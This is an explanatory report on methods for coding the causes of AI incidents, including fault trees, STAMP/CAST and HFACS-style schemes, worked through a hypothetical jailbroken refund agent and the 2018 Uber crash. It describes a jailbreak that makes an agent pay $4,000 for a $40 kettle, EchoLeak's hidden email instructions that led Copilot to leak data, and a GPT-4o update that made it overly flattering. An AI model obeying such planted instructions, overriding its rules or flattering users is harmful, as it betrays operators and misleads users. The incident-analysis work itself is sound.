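An event happens at a particular time, while a standing condition holds over a period. Coders need this distinction because accounts of incidents mostly describe events and can leave out a condition such as a missing cap. Many standing conditions start with an event, such as an employee leaving the cap field blank, and finding that event often shows who could have prevented the harm.

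Omissions need more care, because countless things failed to happen. For example, the retailer didn't hire a second fraud team, and the customer's bank didn't call to ask about the refund. A coder needs a reason to list one omission and not the others, usually that somebody expected the missing thing. The retailer's original plan included adversarial testing, so the lack of testing belongs in the record. If its draft settings included a $100 cap, the missing cap belongs there too.

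Outsiders will rarely have all this evidence. A company's logs may show what the user typed and what the agent did, but the reasons for a skipped test are more likely to be in project plans and approval records. Paeth and colleagues warn that even companies may lack the facts, because their logs lacked detail or were destroyed. Mandatory reporting would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

### Testing the links

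The coder now applies the counterfactual test to each pair of linked entries, asking whether the later one would have happened without the earlier one if everything else had stayed the same. It is easiest to start at the harm and work backwards.

The link from the missing cap to the $4,000 loss is clear, since the draft cap would have limited the loss to $100. If the retailer has kept the same version of the agent, it can also easily check the link from the jailbreak to the payment by replaying the chat without the jailbreak and seeing whether the agent refuses. Investigators of plane crashes can't replay a crash in this way.

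The link from the skipped testing to the agent's weakness is much less certain. Testers might have missed this particular jailbreak, or found it and run out of time to fix it. A coder shouldn't record the link as fact just because testing is a good idea. In the AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, coders mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and keep their reasons beside the relevant passage from the report. The same labels would work for organisational causes.

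Two links in the causal chain remain to be established. The old and new project plans show that staff dropped the testing because of the earlier date. The manager's message shows that the rival's launch led to the earlier date, unless it also gives another reason, such as the holiday season, that would have been enough on its own. Once both links are established, the documents connect competitive pressure to the harm.

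The loss of the American submarine *USS Scorpion* shows how easily people can mistake evidence for half of such a route for evidence of the whole. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, cites the case as an example of the hazard of "permanent rush cultures". The submarine was lost after the Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work because of Cold War demands. That is good evidence that pressure led to skipped work. But the Navy's inquiry could not establish what sank the submarine, so the link from the skipped work to the loss remains "potential", like the one from the retailer's skipped testing.

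The answer to a counterfactual question also depends on what the coder imagines in place of the missing thing. If the retailer's draft settings had contained a $5,000 cap, the hurry would still explain why the agent had no cap, but the planned cap would not have stopped the payment. Coders should therefore write down the alternative they imagined, such as "a $100 cap, as in the draft settings". Sometimes nobody can answer the question. Paeth and colleagues say this about the most basic one, whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, but they don't regard it as a reason to stop recording incidents.

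### Drawing the tree

Once the coder has tested the links, they form a tree with the harm at the top. AND joins causes that were all needed, and OR joins causes that would each have been enough. Engineers call such a diagram a fault tree. In words, the refund tree looks like this:

- The retailer loses $4,000, because
  - the agent agrees to pay $4,000 for a $40 kettle, because
    - the customer sends a jailbreak, AND
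    - the agent is vulnerable to it, possibly because staff skipped adversarial testing
  - AND no cap limits the payment, because staff left it out.
- Staff skipped the testing and left out the cap because managers moved the launch forward.
- Managers moved the launch forward because
  - the rival had launched its agent, AND
  - they decided to match it.

Competitive pressure contributes to two branches of this tree, which affects any risk estimate based on it. Suppose retailers skip adversarial testing in one launch out of ten and leave out the cap in one out of ten. If the two lapses were independent, they would occur together in one launch out of a hundred. If hurry causes both, the figure could be close to one in ten. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations often multiply small probabilities, as in the first calculation, and then ignore the result.

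OR needs a note beside it to show which meaning the coder intends. It can mean that both causes were present and either would have been enough, or that only one was present and the evidence doesn't show which.

*Open Problems* reports that Mylius has demonstrated fault-tree analysis of AI incidents, using language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. This could help coders notice branches they had missed. But the suggestions still need evidence, since a news story about the refund agent wouldn't show whether the retailer's testers would have caught the jailbreak.

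### When two causes were each enough

The counterfactual test clears both causes when each was enough alone, like the jailbreak and the misread returns policy in the earlier version of the refund incident. Lawyers have a repair called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholar Richard Wright gave it this name in the 1980s, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition C is a cause of a harm H if some set S of conditions that actually held meets two requirements:

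- S was sufficient for H.
- S without C was not sufficient for H.

In the version with the misread policy, two sets of conditions were each sufficient for the $4,000 payment. The first consists of the customer's request, the jailbreak, the agent's weakness to it and the missing cap. The second consists of the request, the misread policy and the missing cap. Without the jailbreak, the rest of the first set no longer produces the payment, so the jailbreak is a cause. The misreading is a cause for the same reason in the second set. The retailer's logo isn't a cause, because any sufficient set that includes it is still sufficient without it.

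The missing cap and the request belong to both sets, so the ordinary counterfactual test is enough to identify them. Coders can therefore use this simpler test for most links and reserve the NESS test for places where the tree has an OR.

Coders can still misapply the test when one cause acted before the other could. Suppose the chat log shows that the jailbreak made the agent skip the returns policy. The misreading then played no part, even though it would have led the agent to pay without the jailbreak. To get the right answer, the coder must include the steps between each cause and the payment. The misreading could lead to a payment only if the agent consulted the policy, and it didn't, so the set of conditions that includes the misreading was never complete. This is another reason to build the timeline first.

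A language model can respond differently to the same prompt. If this jailbreak works on the agent three times out of ten, no set of conditions guaranteed the payment. A coder can still count the jailbreak as a contributing factor if it made the payment more likely. How much weight to give it is a separate measurement question.

### Where to stop

Investigators can always extend a causal tree further back. The rival may have launched because its investors wanted growth, and the investors had reasons too. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents have no well-defined start. The "root cause" is the point where investigators stopped, and those looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find somebody suitable. Leveson had examined reports on recent aerospace accidents involving software. Most stopped after assigning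 blame, usually to the operators, and never explained why the operators had made their mistakes.

The same thing can happen with AI. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, though the automated system had also failed to recognise the person the car hit. Kroll and colleagues call people in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because they absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system.

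A sensible rule is to stop tracing causes when the evidence runs out, or when no user of the record could change the next cause back. The retailer would stop at the rival's launch. A regulator might also ask whether other retailers were under the same competitive pressure. A public database has many kinds of users, so its coders should follow the evidence as far as it goes. They should also record why they stopped, because finding no sign of competitive pressure and not looking for it would look the same in a table of totals.

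### The case against chains

Besides criticising stopping rules, Leveson thinks that explaining accidents as chains of events leads investigators to miss important causes. One of her examples is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer matched this to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains.

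Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson gives seven explanations for the link between the clearance and the typing error. The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot. The pilot changed course without verifying the effect on the flight path. The printed chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer did not. The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list wasn't the nearest. The airline had not prepared its crews for duplicate identifiers. The company that supplied the charts and the navigation data had not told airlines how the two differed. No worldwide standard covered navigation databases. Each explanation fully accounts for the link, so an investigator's choice of one depends more on the investigator than on the crash.

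This is a strong argument against single-label coding but a weaker one against trees, since a tree can include all seven. Leveson accepts that chains can branch, but she still objects that people who think in chains look for failures close to the accident, and that slow changes in how an organisation works are hard to draw as events.

Leveson uses Bhopal as an example of slow change. Before the gas disaster of 1984, the pesticide plant's owners had cut costs by switching off refrigeration, putting off maintenance and reducing the workforce. On the night of the accident, a worker washing pipes left out a slip disk, a part meant to block the flow. Leveson argues that if this mistake had not set off the disaster, something else would have. Nobody can test that claim directly. A similar leak a year earlier partly supports it by showing that triggers were not rare. But that leak caused no catastrophe,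 so a trigger alone was not always enough.

Her argument exposes a weakness in the counterfactual test. The missing slip disk was necessary for the leak that night, but perhaps not for an eventual disaster at that plant. Similarly, if the refund agent's customer had been honest, another would probably have tried a jailbreak before long. A coder should therefore ask whether a factor was necessary for this harm, and also whether it was necessary for harms of this kind. Misuse by this customer was necessary for this harm but probably not for harms of this kind, while the missing cap was necessary for both.

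### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives a recent account of it. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, in which losses occur when a system's controls do not keep it within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which feedback keeps up to date. If the picture is wrong, the controller may do something dangerous even though no part has broken.

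She illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. The protective devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded.

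A short causal chain would end with the operators, who had raised the heat when it was already too high. But they had no training in starting up the plant. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. They also believed, as everyone at the plant did, that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once confirmed this in tests, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

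The closed outlet shows that a safeguard can also be a cause, which coders can overlook because they tend to list safeguards only when they are missing. In her earlier paper, Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the second added as a precaution. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions, while the control software worked perfectly.

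CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the STAMP method for investigating a loss. Its companion, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), uses similar steps to look for possible losses in advance. For the refund agent, a CAST investigation would go roughly as follows.

The analysis begins with the loss and the limit that should have prevented it. The retailer lost $4,000, and the limit was that no refund should exceed what the customer had paid. In this analysis, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. The hazard here was that the agent could refund more than the customer had paid.

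The investigators then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. At the retailer, managers set the launch date, staff choose the agent's settings and tests, and the agent issues refunds. Reports should travel the other way, from payments to staff and from staff to managers.

The next step is to look for unsafe control actions, which include a controller acting wrongly, acting at the wrong time or failing to act. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) lists five parts of a full description: the controller, the type of action, the action itself, the context and the hazard it leads to. For example, the agent (controller) issues (type) a refund (action) larger than the purchase price (context), which takes the system past its limit (hazard).

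Finally, they ask why each action seemed reasonable at the time. The answers for the refund agent are invented here, but in a real case they would come mostly from interviews and records.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Why it seemed reasonable, or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Moved the launch forward without asking which checks would go | They feared losing customers to the rival, and nobody told them what staff had dropped |
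| Staff | Launched without a cap or adversarial testing | They thought the agent's written refund rule was enough, and the new date left little time |
| Agent | Paid $4,000 for a $40 kettle | The jailbreak overrode its refund rule, and no other check covered the amount |

Most of this also appears in the tree. The main addition is the missing feedback. Managers never learned which checks had been dropped to meet the earlier date, and staff had no report that would have shown an unusual refund. Because neither gap is an event, a coder working backwards from the payment could easily miss both. The gaps also suggest requiring managers to see a list of dropped checks before they approve a launch, a remedy that would still work the next time a rival moved first.

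The customer is harder to account for. Kroll and colleagues say that investigators should generally assume the people who run a system were acting in good faith. That is fair to the staff, but the customer was committing fraud. According to Leveson, STPA covers both intentional and unintentional causes without distinguishing between them. That is fine for an engineer who only wants to stop improper refunds, but anyone classifying compound harms needs the distinction and would have to add the label "misuse" afterwards.

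### Choosing between the two

The bigger obstacle is a lack of information. Leveson praises the Dutch Safety Board's official investigation of the Moerdijk explosion, but the Board's report does not explain why the control system gave operators so little help during a restart. She can also only guess at some of the reasons for management's decisions. A coder with three news stories about a chatbot will know far less, and may be tempted to guess when filling in the last column of the table.

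Coders who work from public reports will usually do better with a tree and a list of organisational conditions like those in layered schemes such as HFACS. A company that investigates its own incident can interview people and read their messages, so it can gain much more from CAST.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead recommends choosing a method based on how the risk develops. He recommends traditional methods for linear paths and methods such as STPA for non-linear ones, which involve feedback loops or cascading failures. In the refund incident, the path from the jailbreak to the payment is linear, but the race between the retailers may well be a loop, because an early launch by one gives the other a reason to hurry its next release. A tree can show one turn of that loop but is an awkward way to show all of it.

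Systems models can also leave out relevant parties. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP, but they warn that "an analysis is only valid inside the frame it draws", and that a more detailed frame makes people more likely to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. The diagram of the refund agent runs from the retailer's managers to the payments. It omits the company that built the underlying model, even though that company might have known about the jailbreak for months. A tree would omit the company just as easily, but a full control diagram looks more complete. Investigators should state where they set the boundary and who is just outside it.

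### What studies of these methods found

The most direct comparison that Leveson cites comes from a fertiliser plant. One team of experts had reviewed part of the plant with HAZOP, a standard method for finding ways a process could deviate from its design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which knew nothing about the fire, applied STPA to the same early design information and found the flaw with less than half as many people and less than half as much time. The result is impressive, but it concerns one incident at one plant, not an AI system, and Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

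Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three AI systems: a linear regression model in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system in Canada that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main concepts and steps carried over, but needed adapting because AI systems can be opaque, act with some autonomy and produce complex outputs. These difficulties varied between the three systems. People also disagree about which images are harmful, so harm was harder to define than in aviation, where everyone agrees that a plane shouldn't crash.

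The researchers report that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helped them detect hazards that build up from several separate issues, and trace each harm to someone who could reduce it. Both would be valuable for compound harms. But the researchers were judging their own analyses, and they had chosen systems whose developers would work closely with them. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. The study shows that STPA can work on AI systems with that kind of access, but the researchers didn't test whether a simpler method would have found the same hazards.

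For an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers introduced STPA and an older method that rates the ways each part can fail, then asked for first reactions. The interviews suggested that both methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The participants were judging methods that had just been explained to them, and their jobs probably made them more receptive than their colleagues.

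Both studies covered the use of STPA before anything has gone wrong, so they provide little evidence about how well CAST explains an AI incident afterwards. In 2026, Kroll and colleagues still listed as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness would carry over to AI. The complaint about pace may matter less after a loss, when the launch date has passed and managers want to know how the money was lost.

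## Recording contributing factors at several levels

A causal tree explains one incident well, but coders can't tally factors across many trees because each coder draws and words the branches differently. Factors in CAST analyses are no easier to tally. To compare incidents, coders need a shared list of contributing factors, grouped into levels from the last act before the harm back to the organisation behind it. At each level, they ask what contributed to the harm.

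A list of incident types can't record contributing factors. The type "fraud" covers both the refund-agent incident and a phone scam with a cloned voice, which have few causes in common. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) calls observable characteristics "phenotypical" and underlying factors "genotypical". It compares three public databases of AI incidents and finds that their fields tended to cover details such as sector and location but missed critical information about causes.

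A record can list an incident's contributing factors alongside its primary type. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, researchers coded the two separately for each healthcare investigation. Two of them classified 40 investigations independently and agreed almost perfectly on the type, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.95. For the contributing factors, one researcher analysed each report, and the group met weekly to settle unclear cases.

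### HFACS, the aviation scheme

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for aviation, has four levels. The usual version divides them into 19 categories.

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitations; communication, coordination and planning; fitness for duty |
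| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |

Analysts start with the unsafe act and work upwards, as *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes. If a tired pilot misreads an altimeter, the analysts record a perceptual error and an adverse physiological state. Then they ask who drew up the roster and whether the airline had enough pilots.

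Coders agree fairly well on a factor's level but less well on its category. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 trained coders 95 causal factors from real accident reports. On average, two coders chose the same level 84.8% of the time (alpha 0.79) and the same category 68.7% of the time (alpha 0.67). The alpha for levels is just below the usual threshold for firm conclusions, and the alpha for categories is at the minimum for tentative ones. Alpha for individual categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for the physical environment.

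Supervision was the weakest of the four levels, at 0.73. For one factor, 36% of coders chose "failure to correct a known problem", 34% chose "inadequate supervision" and 14% chose "communication, coordination and planning". This is a bad sign for classifying compound AI harms, because many of the decisions that matter are about supervision, such as a manager's decision to launch without a check.

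Ergai's coders also had an easier task than most, because they only had to sort factors that somebody else had already found. In the journal version of the study, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) add that the coders had just finished a two-day workshop and that the list contained exactly five factors for each category.

For *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (2010), O'Connor, Walliser and Philips gave 22 military officers a harder task, which was to code an interview with someone who had been through a dangerous aviation incident. The officers used the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed "nanocodes". Overall agreement looked good, with a mean kappa of 0.75, but most of it was about factors that had not contributed. At least half of the officers agreed on 84.4% of the unselected codes, but at least half agreed that the factor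 was a cause for only 22.5% of the selected codes.

People who use HFACS disagree about what such results mean. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that they had relied on overall scores and so misrepresented three of the studies. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground mishap because the Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. Shappell blamed the nanocodes and replied that it seemed "imprudent" to discard the whole framework instead of cutting them.

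Ergai's figures for the four levels support Shappell, though Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers. The 19 categories are harder to defend. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, a study of 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force, found kappa values from 0.44 to 0.83 depending on the category, a range close to Ergai's. Readers can put some trust in a count of organisational factors, but much less in a count of supervisory violations.

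### A scheme for AI agents

HFACS describes what people do, and some of its categories, such as fitness for duty, do not apply to software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and payment accounts. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

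| Category | Subcategory | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | Poisoned, false or sensitive data; data that enables misuse; gaps in the data; feedback that rewards the wrong goal or the wrong trade-off; poisoned feedback |
| System | Learning methods | Unwanted memorisation; forgetting; undesirable inferences; reinforcement of the wrong behaviour; failure to learn the intended behaviour robustly |
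| System | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Too vague; encourages bad behaviour by accident |
| System | Scaffolding (the code around the model) | Doesn't work as intended; works poorly, for example by failing to filter inputs |
| Contextual | Task definition | Unclear task; limits on time or other resources; conflicting instructions |
| Contextual | Tools | Unavailable; faulty; hard to monitor for errors; open to attack; more access than the task needs |
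| Contextual | Information | Inaccessible; non-existent; poor; open to malicious inputs; includes sensitive data |
| Cognitive | Observation | Wrong expectations; missing what is relevant; attending to what is irrelevant; too little memory |
| Cognitive | Understanding | Conclusions from insufficient or misleading information or from wrong assumptions; misinterpretation |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | Misreading what people want; wrong priorities; losing track of the goal; unworkable plans; too few alternatives; wrong criteria |
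| Cognitive | Action execution | Failing to act; ignoring errors along the way; acting incorrectly |

System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs, while contextual factors vary with the deployment. Both can lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate causes of the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

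Causes can also combine within a single category. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model too flattering. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used feedback from users, and suspected that changes that looked beneficial individually had combined to cause the problem. A coder allowed to record only one system factor would have no good way to choose it.

Each category needs different evidence, which Ezell and colleagues set out in some detail:

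| Evidence | Contents | Factors it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts and scaffolding records | System |
| Activity logs | User prompts and outside information, such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and timestamps | All three |
| System documentation | Technical documents, change logs, and artefacts such as code | System |
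| System access | Settings and access to the model, mainly for replaying the incident | All three |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, instructions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual |

Cognitive errors are the hardest to establish. An investigator has to infer them from the agent's reasoning and actions or from a replay, and Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. The logs may also have been deleted. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if a harm came to light two months later, this part of the record might be blank. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. It would be sensible to do the same for agents that handle refunds.

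One demonstration of the scheme uses EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and reported. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information was enough to identify a contextual factor (the malicious email) and a system factor (scaffolding that did not filter it). At the cognitive level, Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Only Microsoft's logs could help determine which.

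Some factors fit two categories. An agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues tell analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy, or both. This is good advice for an engineer fixing one incident, but it could make a database inconsistent, because two coders with different remedies in mind will file the same factor in different categories.

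### Coding the refund agent

| Factor | Category | Subcategory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's jailbreak | Contextual | Information: malicious input | Chat log |
| No refund cap | Contextual or system | Tools: too much access; or scaffolding: no check on the amount | Settings file |
| Weakness to the jailbreak | System | Perhaps learning methods: refund rule not learned robustly | Replay shows the weakness, but its origin needs the developer's records |
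| Agent puts the customer's request above its refund rule | Cognitive | Decision-making: wrong priorities | Chat log and written reasoning |

Under the rule for overlapping categories, a retailer that plans to set a limit in the payment account would call the missing cap a contextual factor, and one that plans to add a check to the agent's code would call it a system factor. A database should tell its coders to mark both categories. Coders could also miss the cap, because Ezell and colleagues discuss excessive tool access in their text but leave it out of the full list in their appendix.

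The scheme covers the malicious prompt but not the customer's intention. A researcher testing the agent with permission could write the same prompt, so the record still needs the label "misuse" beside these factors.

The skipped tests, the earlier launch date and the rival have no place at all. It's tempting to call the rival part of the context, but Ezell and colleagues define context by the agent's task, tools and information, and the rival's launch changed none of these directly. It changed what the retailer's managers did. Ezell and colleagues say that the human-factors methods they draw on trace causes back to organisational practices, yet their own categories begin with the system. They also say that their list isn't exhaustive, so a coder can add an organisational level without contradicting them:

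| Organisational factor | In the refund-agent incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Staff drop adversarial testing and leave out the cap | Old and new project plans; draft and final settings |
| Schedule and resources | Managers move the launch forward | Message to staff |
| Outside pressure | The rival's launch prompts the move | The same message, which names the rival |

HFACS could supply the first two rows, since its top level includes process and resource management. But none of its 19 categories covers rivals or regulators, so the third row has to be new.

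### How two studies coded causes

Two studies from 2025 let coders record several causes for each incident. Neither found many incidents that had them.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, all from the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers coded them independently in weekly batches and met to resolve disagreements. They found organisational causes in 117 incidents, human causes in 69, technical causes in 25, developers' decisions in 10 and governmental causes in 8. For 15 incidents, the reports gave no information about the cause.

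The large organisational share partly reflects the choice of incidents. The most prominent organisational cause was a failure to inform people or get their consent, as one would expect in a sample of privacy cases. The 58% figure therefore doesn't apply to AI incidents in general.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of them trained on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They used 14 "sociotechnical failure modes" in four groups:

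| Group | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), breach of contextual norms (36), weak robustness to adversarial prompts (19), failed guardrails (13), poor commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about limits (3) |
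| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

Li and colleagues' clearest example of a harm with more than one cause is false information in court. An AI system invented the material (hallucination), and a user presented it without checking it (improper use). They judge that the harm needed both, but describe their overall analysis as correlational because incident reports rarely establish causes.

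This seldom happened. The counts for the 14 modes add up to 557, so if every incident had at least one mode, at most 58 of the 499 (12%) had more than one. In the other study, the counts add up to 229 causes across the 187 incidents with a known cause, so at most 42 of its 202 incidents, about a fifth, had causes in more than one group.

These low figures probably result more from the coding than from how harms actually occur. Li and colleagues told coders to mark all the modes that applied, but defined a mode as the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". A coder who follows that definition will usually mark only one. Both studies also warn that problems inside companies are probably underreported.

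Neither study has a category for competitive pressure. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a rushed product launch appears only as an example of poor data protection. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, the refund-agent incident would count as malicious use and weak robustness. Those two labels are better than one, but they omit everything that happened at the retailer before the launch. Letting coders choose several causes doesn't help much if the list omits the one they need.

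### The Uber crash of 2018

Accident investigators with good access to a company can record factors at more levels. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

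The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which it could have used to predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, and then to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision completely. The operator, whose job was to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

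The NTSB reports its conclusions as one "probable cause" and a list of contributing factors:

| Role | Finding |
|---|---|
| Probable cause | The operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her |
| Contributing | Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks |
| Contributing | Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators |
| Contributing | Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works |
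| Contributing | The pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired |
| Contributing | Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing |

The NTSB attributes the three Uber factors to an inadequate safety culture. This format is more useful than a single label because it shows that the company and the state contributed, as well as the operator. But the list omits the driving system's failure to recognise the woman and the decision to hold back the brakes. Both appear among the report's separate findings, where the NTSB treats the recognition failure as a known limitation whose risk Uber did not manage.

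A coder who copied only the official list would therefore record no malfunction, but the counterfactual test suggests there was one. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. An independent replay would be better evidence, because Uber had an interest in praising its new software, but a coder should still record the malfunction.

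Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account of the disabled emergency brake nine months before the NTSB adopted its report. They mentioned both the fear of looking bad next to competitors and the pressure on engineers to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit because of its poor market prospects.

| Point | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Early enough for emergency braking to work | Early, but the system didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact |
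| Emergency braking | Engineers switched it off | Uber disabled Volvo's built-in system during testing and limited emergency braking in its own |
| Reason | Fear of looking bad beside competitors; pressure to impress the chief executive | Concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, according to Uber |
| Operator | Not discussed | Probable cause |

The NTSB's account is better on the mechanics because it shows that there were two braking systems and that early detection was of little use without recognition. Both accounts may be right about the reasons. A car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it and makes a poor demonstration, and engineers could have worried about both.

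Competitive pressure can be coded as a plausible contributing factor in the Uber crash, but not as an established one. The NTSB took its explanation of the braking design from Uber, which had little reason to volunteer that it was worried about rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name no witness and reproduce no internal document in their short article.

Uber's removal of the second operator is another example. Fortune reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB found that the cut increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. Fortune also reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, so the race to build self-driving cars doesn't fully explain Uber's decision.

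### What counts as evidence of competitive pressure

A coder should record competitive pressure as established only if evidence shows both that rivalry influenced a decision and what that decision changed. If evidence shows only one of these, the coder should record competitive pressure as possible. Whether the change contributed to the harm should be tested separately.

Internal messages are usually the best evidence of motive, especially those written before the harm, when nobody yet had a reason to explain it. The manager's message about the refund agent is a good example because it names the rival. Schedules and project plans show that a date moved and which checks were removed, but seldom why.

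Testimony can fill either gap, but a coder needs to consider who is speaking. A former employee may bear a grudge, and managers may exaggerate the pressure they were under because it sounds better than admitting they didn't think about the problem. If a factor rests on one witness and no supporting document, the coder should normally record it only as possible.

Evidence of competitive pressure must also concern rivalry. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* describes a whistleblower's claim that a self-driving company put growth before safety. A company with no competitors might do the same, so the claim supports a profit motive but not competitive pressure. In the Uber case, fear of looking bad beside other companies' cars would count, but wanting to impress the chief executive would count only if the chief executive was reacting to rivals.

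The refund-agent incident meets this standard, but few public incidents will. A database that applies the standard will understate competitive pressure, which is acceptable as long as readers can see how often anyone looked for it.

### "Absent" and "not investigated"

Many studies don't distinguish factors that investigators ruled out from factors they never checked. In *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accident reports, coders entered 1 when a report explicitly identified a factor as a cause or contributor, and 0, meaning "absent", otherwise. A tired driver whom nobody asked about sleep would get the same 0 for fatigue as a driver investigators found to be well rested.

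The NTSB's Uber report is more useful here because it lists what the investigators ruled out. The operator's licence, experience, fatigue and possible drug use were not factors, and neither was the car's mechanical condition. A coder can mark those as absent. The findings neither list competitive pressure as a factor nor rule it out, so marking it absent would be wrong.

Four values are enough for each level: present, absent, unresolved and not investigated. "Absent" means somebody looked and found good reason to exclude the factor. "Unresolved" means somebody looked and could not tell. "Not investigated" should be the default, and also covers reports that do not show whether anybody looked.

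Suppose a database has 100 incidents. Investigators found competitive pressure in 5, ruled it out in 5 and never considered it in the other 90. If the database codes the factor only as present or absent, the 90 count as absent and the rate is 5%. Among the 10 incidents that investigators checked, it is 50%. Neither figure is a good estimate for all 100, since investigators probably checked where they already suspected something. But if the database records "not considered" as a separate value, readers who see it won't mistake 5% for the measured rate.

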